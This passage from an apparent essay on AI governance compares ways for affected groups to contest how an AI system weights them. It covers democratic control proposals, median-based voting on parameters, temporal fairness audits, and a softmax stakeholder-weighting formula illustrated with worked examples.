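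The multiplier was part of a measurement rather than an aggregation weight, but it was easier to challenge because it was a single published number, everyone could see whom it disadvantaged, a better equation was available, and one body could impose the change. A group disadvantaged under APPA would have none of these unless the developer kept a log. There seems to be no public case yet of a group getting a weight changed in the training of a language model.

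Public comment and seats on the deciding body are less adversarial, but their value depends on when the group is heard and who makes the final decision. The lung network took comments after the new weights were in use, and the patient representatives on its committee could only advise the board. A seat helps more if its holder can delay a decision until the body has answered the group's objections.

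### Putting the settings to a vote

Bachmann and colleagues propose collective control over the whole development of an AI system, from whether to build it to how it behaves after release. They recognize that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages. They want these weights set democratically too, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override the public.

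They match each stage to a known type of voting problem. For numerical thresholds, they suggest procedures based on the median, which limit the influence of extreme or strategic answers. Suppose the agency's three groups vote on APPA's temperature. A, the best-served group, asks for 5, which would make the weights almost equal. B asks for 0.5, and C asks for 0.1. If each group has one vote, the median is 0.5. If each resident has one vote, the median is 5, because A has 60% of the residents. So the agency also has to decide how to weight this vote, and the choice between groups and residents largely determines the result.

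This regress also applies to a council, because someone has to allocate its seats. But it is better to end the regress with a public decision than with a default in someone's code, because people can see who made a public decision and try to replace them.

The paper's ideas about measurement may be more immediately useful to a group with a complaint. One is to test whether taking part ever hurts a group. An auditor runs the system with and without the group's stated preferences and counts how often the group does better without them. Another is temporal fairness, which means not neglecting the same people over a long series of decisions. The paper's example is a chatbot that keeps leaving out a university that offers suitable courses. This matches C's problem, since each omission is trivial on its own and the unfairness appears only over the series.

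Bachmann and colleagues are cautious about requiring equal treatment. The standard axiom of anonymity, which says that voters' identities don't matter, would forbid any group weights, even for people the system affects more than others. A system that ignores everybody would also satisfy it. But they leave open who the stakeholders are and how to assess their relative importance, which is what C and the agency disagree about. Their model of a finished system also leaves the operator out of the list of stakeholders, because the operator ultimately decides how the system works. The proposal therefore adds more to participation than to accountability in Bovens's sense.

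### Computing the stakeholders' weights by formula

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose to calculate how much each stakeholder counts. Their framework scores the danger that an AI system poses to democracy, and a high score can lead to restrictions or a suspension. Seven groups take part, including technical experts, industry, regulators and affected communities. Each group gets a total:

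total = log(probability of the fitted risk model, given the group's view) + b × expertise + c × impact

A softmax then turns the seven totals into weights. The coefficient b on expertise ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The coefficient c on impact ranges from 0.8 to 2.0 and is highest for affected communities.

Suppose expertise and impact run from 0 to 1 and all groups find the risk model equally probable. Experts have coefficients of 1.5 for expertise and 0.8 for impact, and the five remaining groups have 1 for both. Affected communities have 0.5 for expertise and either 2.0 or 1.2 for impact. Both of these impact coefficients are within the permitted range and higher than any other group's.

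| Group | Expertise | Impact | Weight if communities' c is 2.0 | Weight if it is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected communities | 0.2 | 0.9 | 27% | 15% |
| Technical experts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | 21% |
| Each of the other five | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11% | 13% |

The communities outweigh the experts in one case but not in the other. To use the formula, people must decide whether c should be 2.0 or 1.2 instead of deciding directly how much affected communities should count. That choice is no easier, and it is much harder to discuss in a public meeting. Someone also has to score each group's expertise and impact.

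The first term also reduces a group's weight when the group considers the model less probable than others do. A softmax takes the exponential of each total, which undoes the logarithm, so before rescaling, a group's weight is proportional to the probability of the model given its view. If affected communities consider the model half as probable as everyone else does, their weight drops from 27% to 16%.

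Sahoo and Chhawacharia argue that every method of assessing risk contains political choices, and that their framework makes the trade-offs visible and open to challenge. This is an advantage over an unexamined default, since C could at least object to a particular coefficient. They concede that the weighting assumes rational behaviour and may overlook power and strategic manipulation, and that it is unclear how to identify legitimate community representatives.

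Parts of the framework that don't depend on the formula may protect a group better. Affected communities can petition for an independent review, in which the company deploying the system must show that it has reduced the risk. If the groups can't agree after deliberating, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities prevails, whatever their weight.
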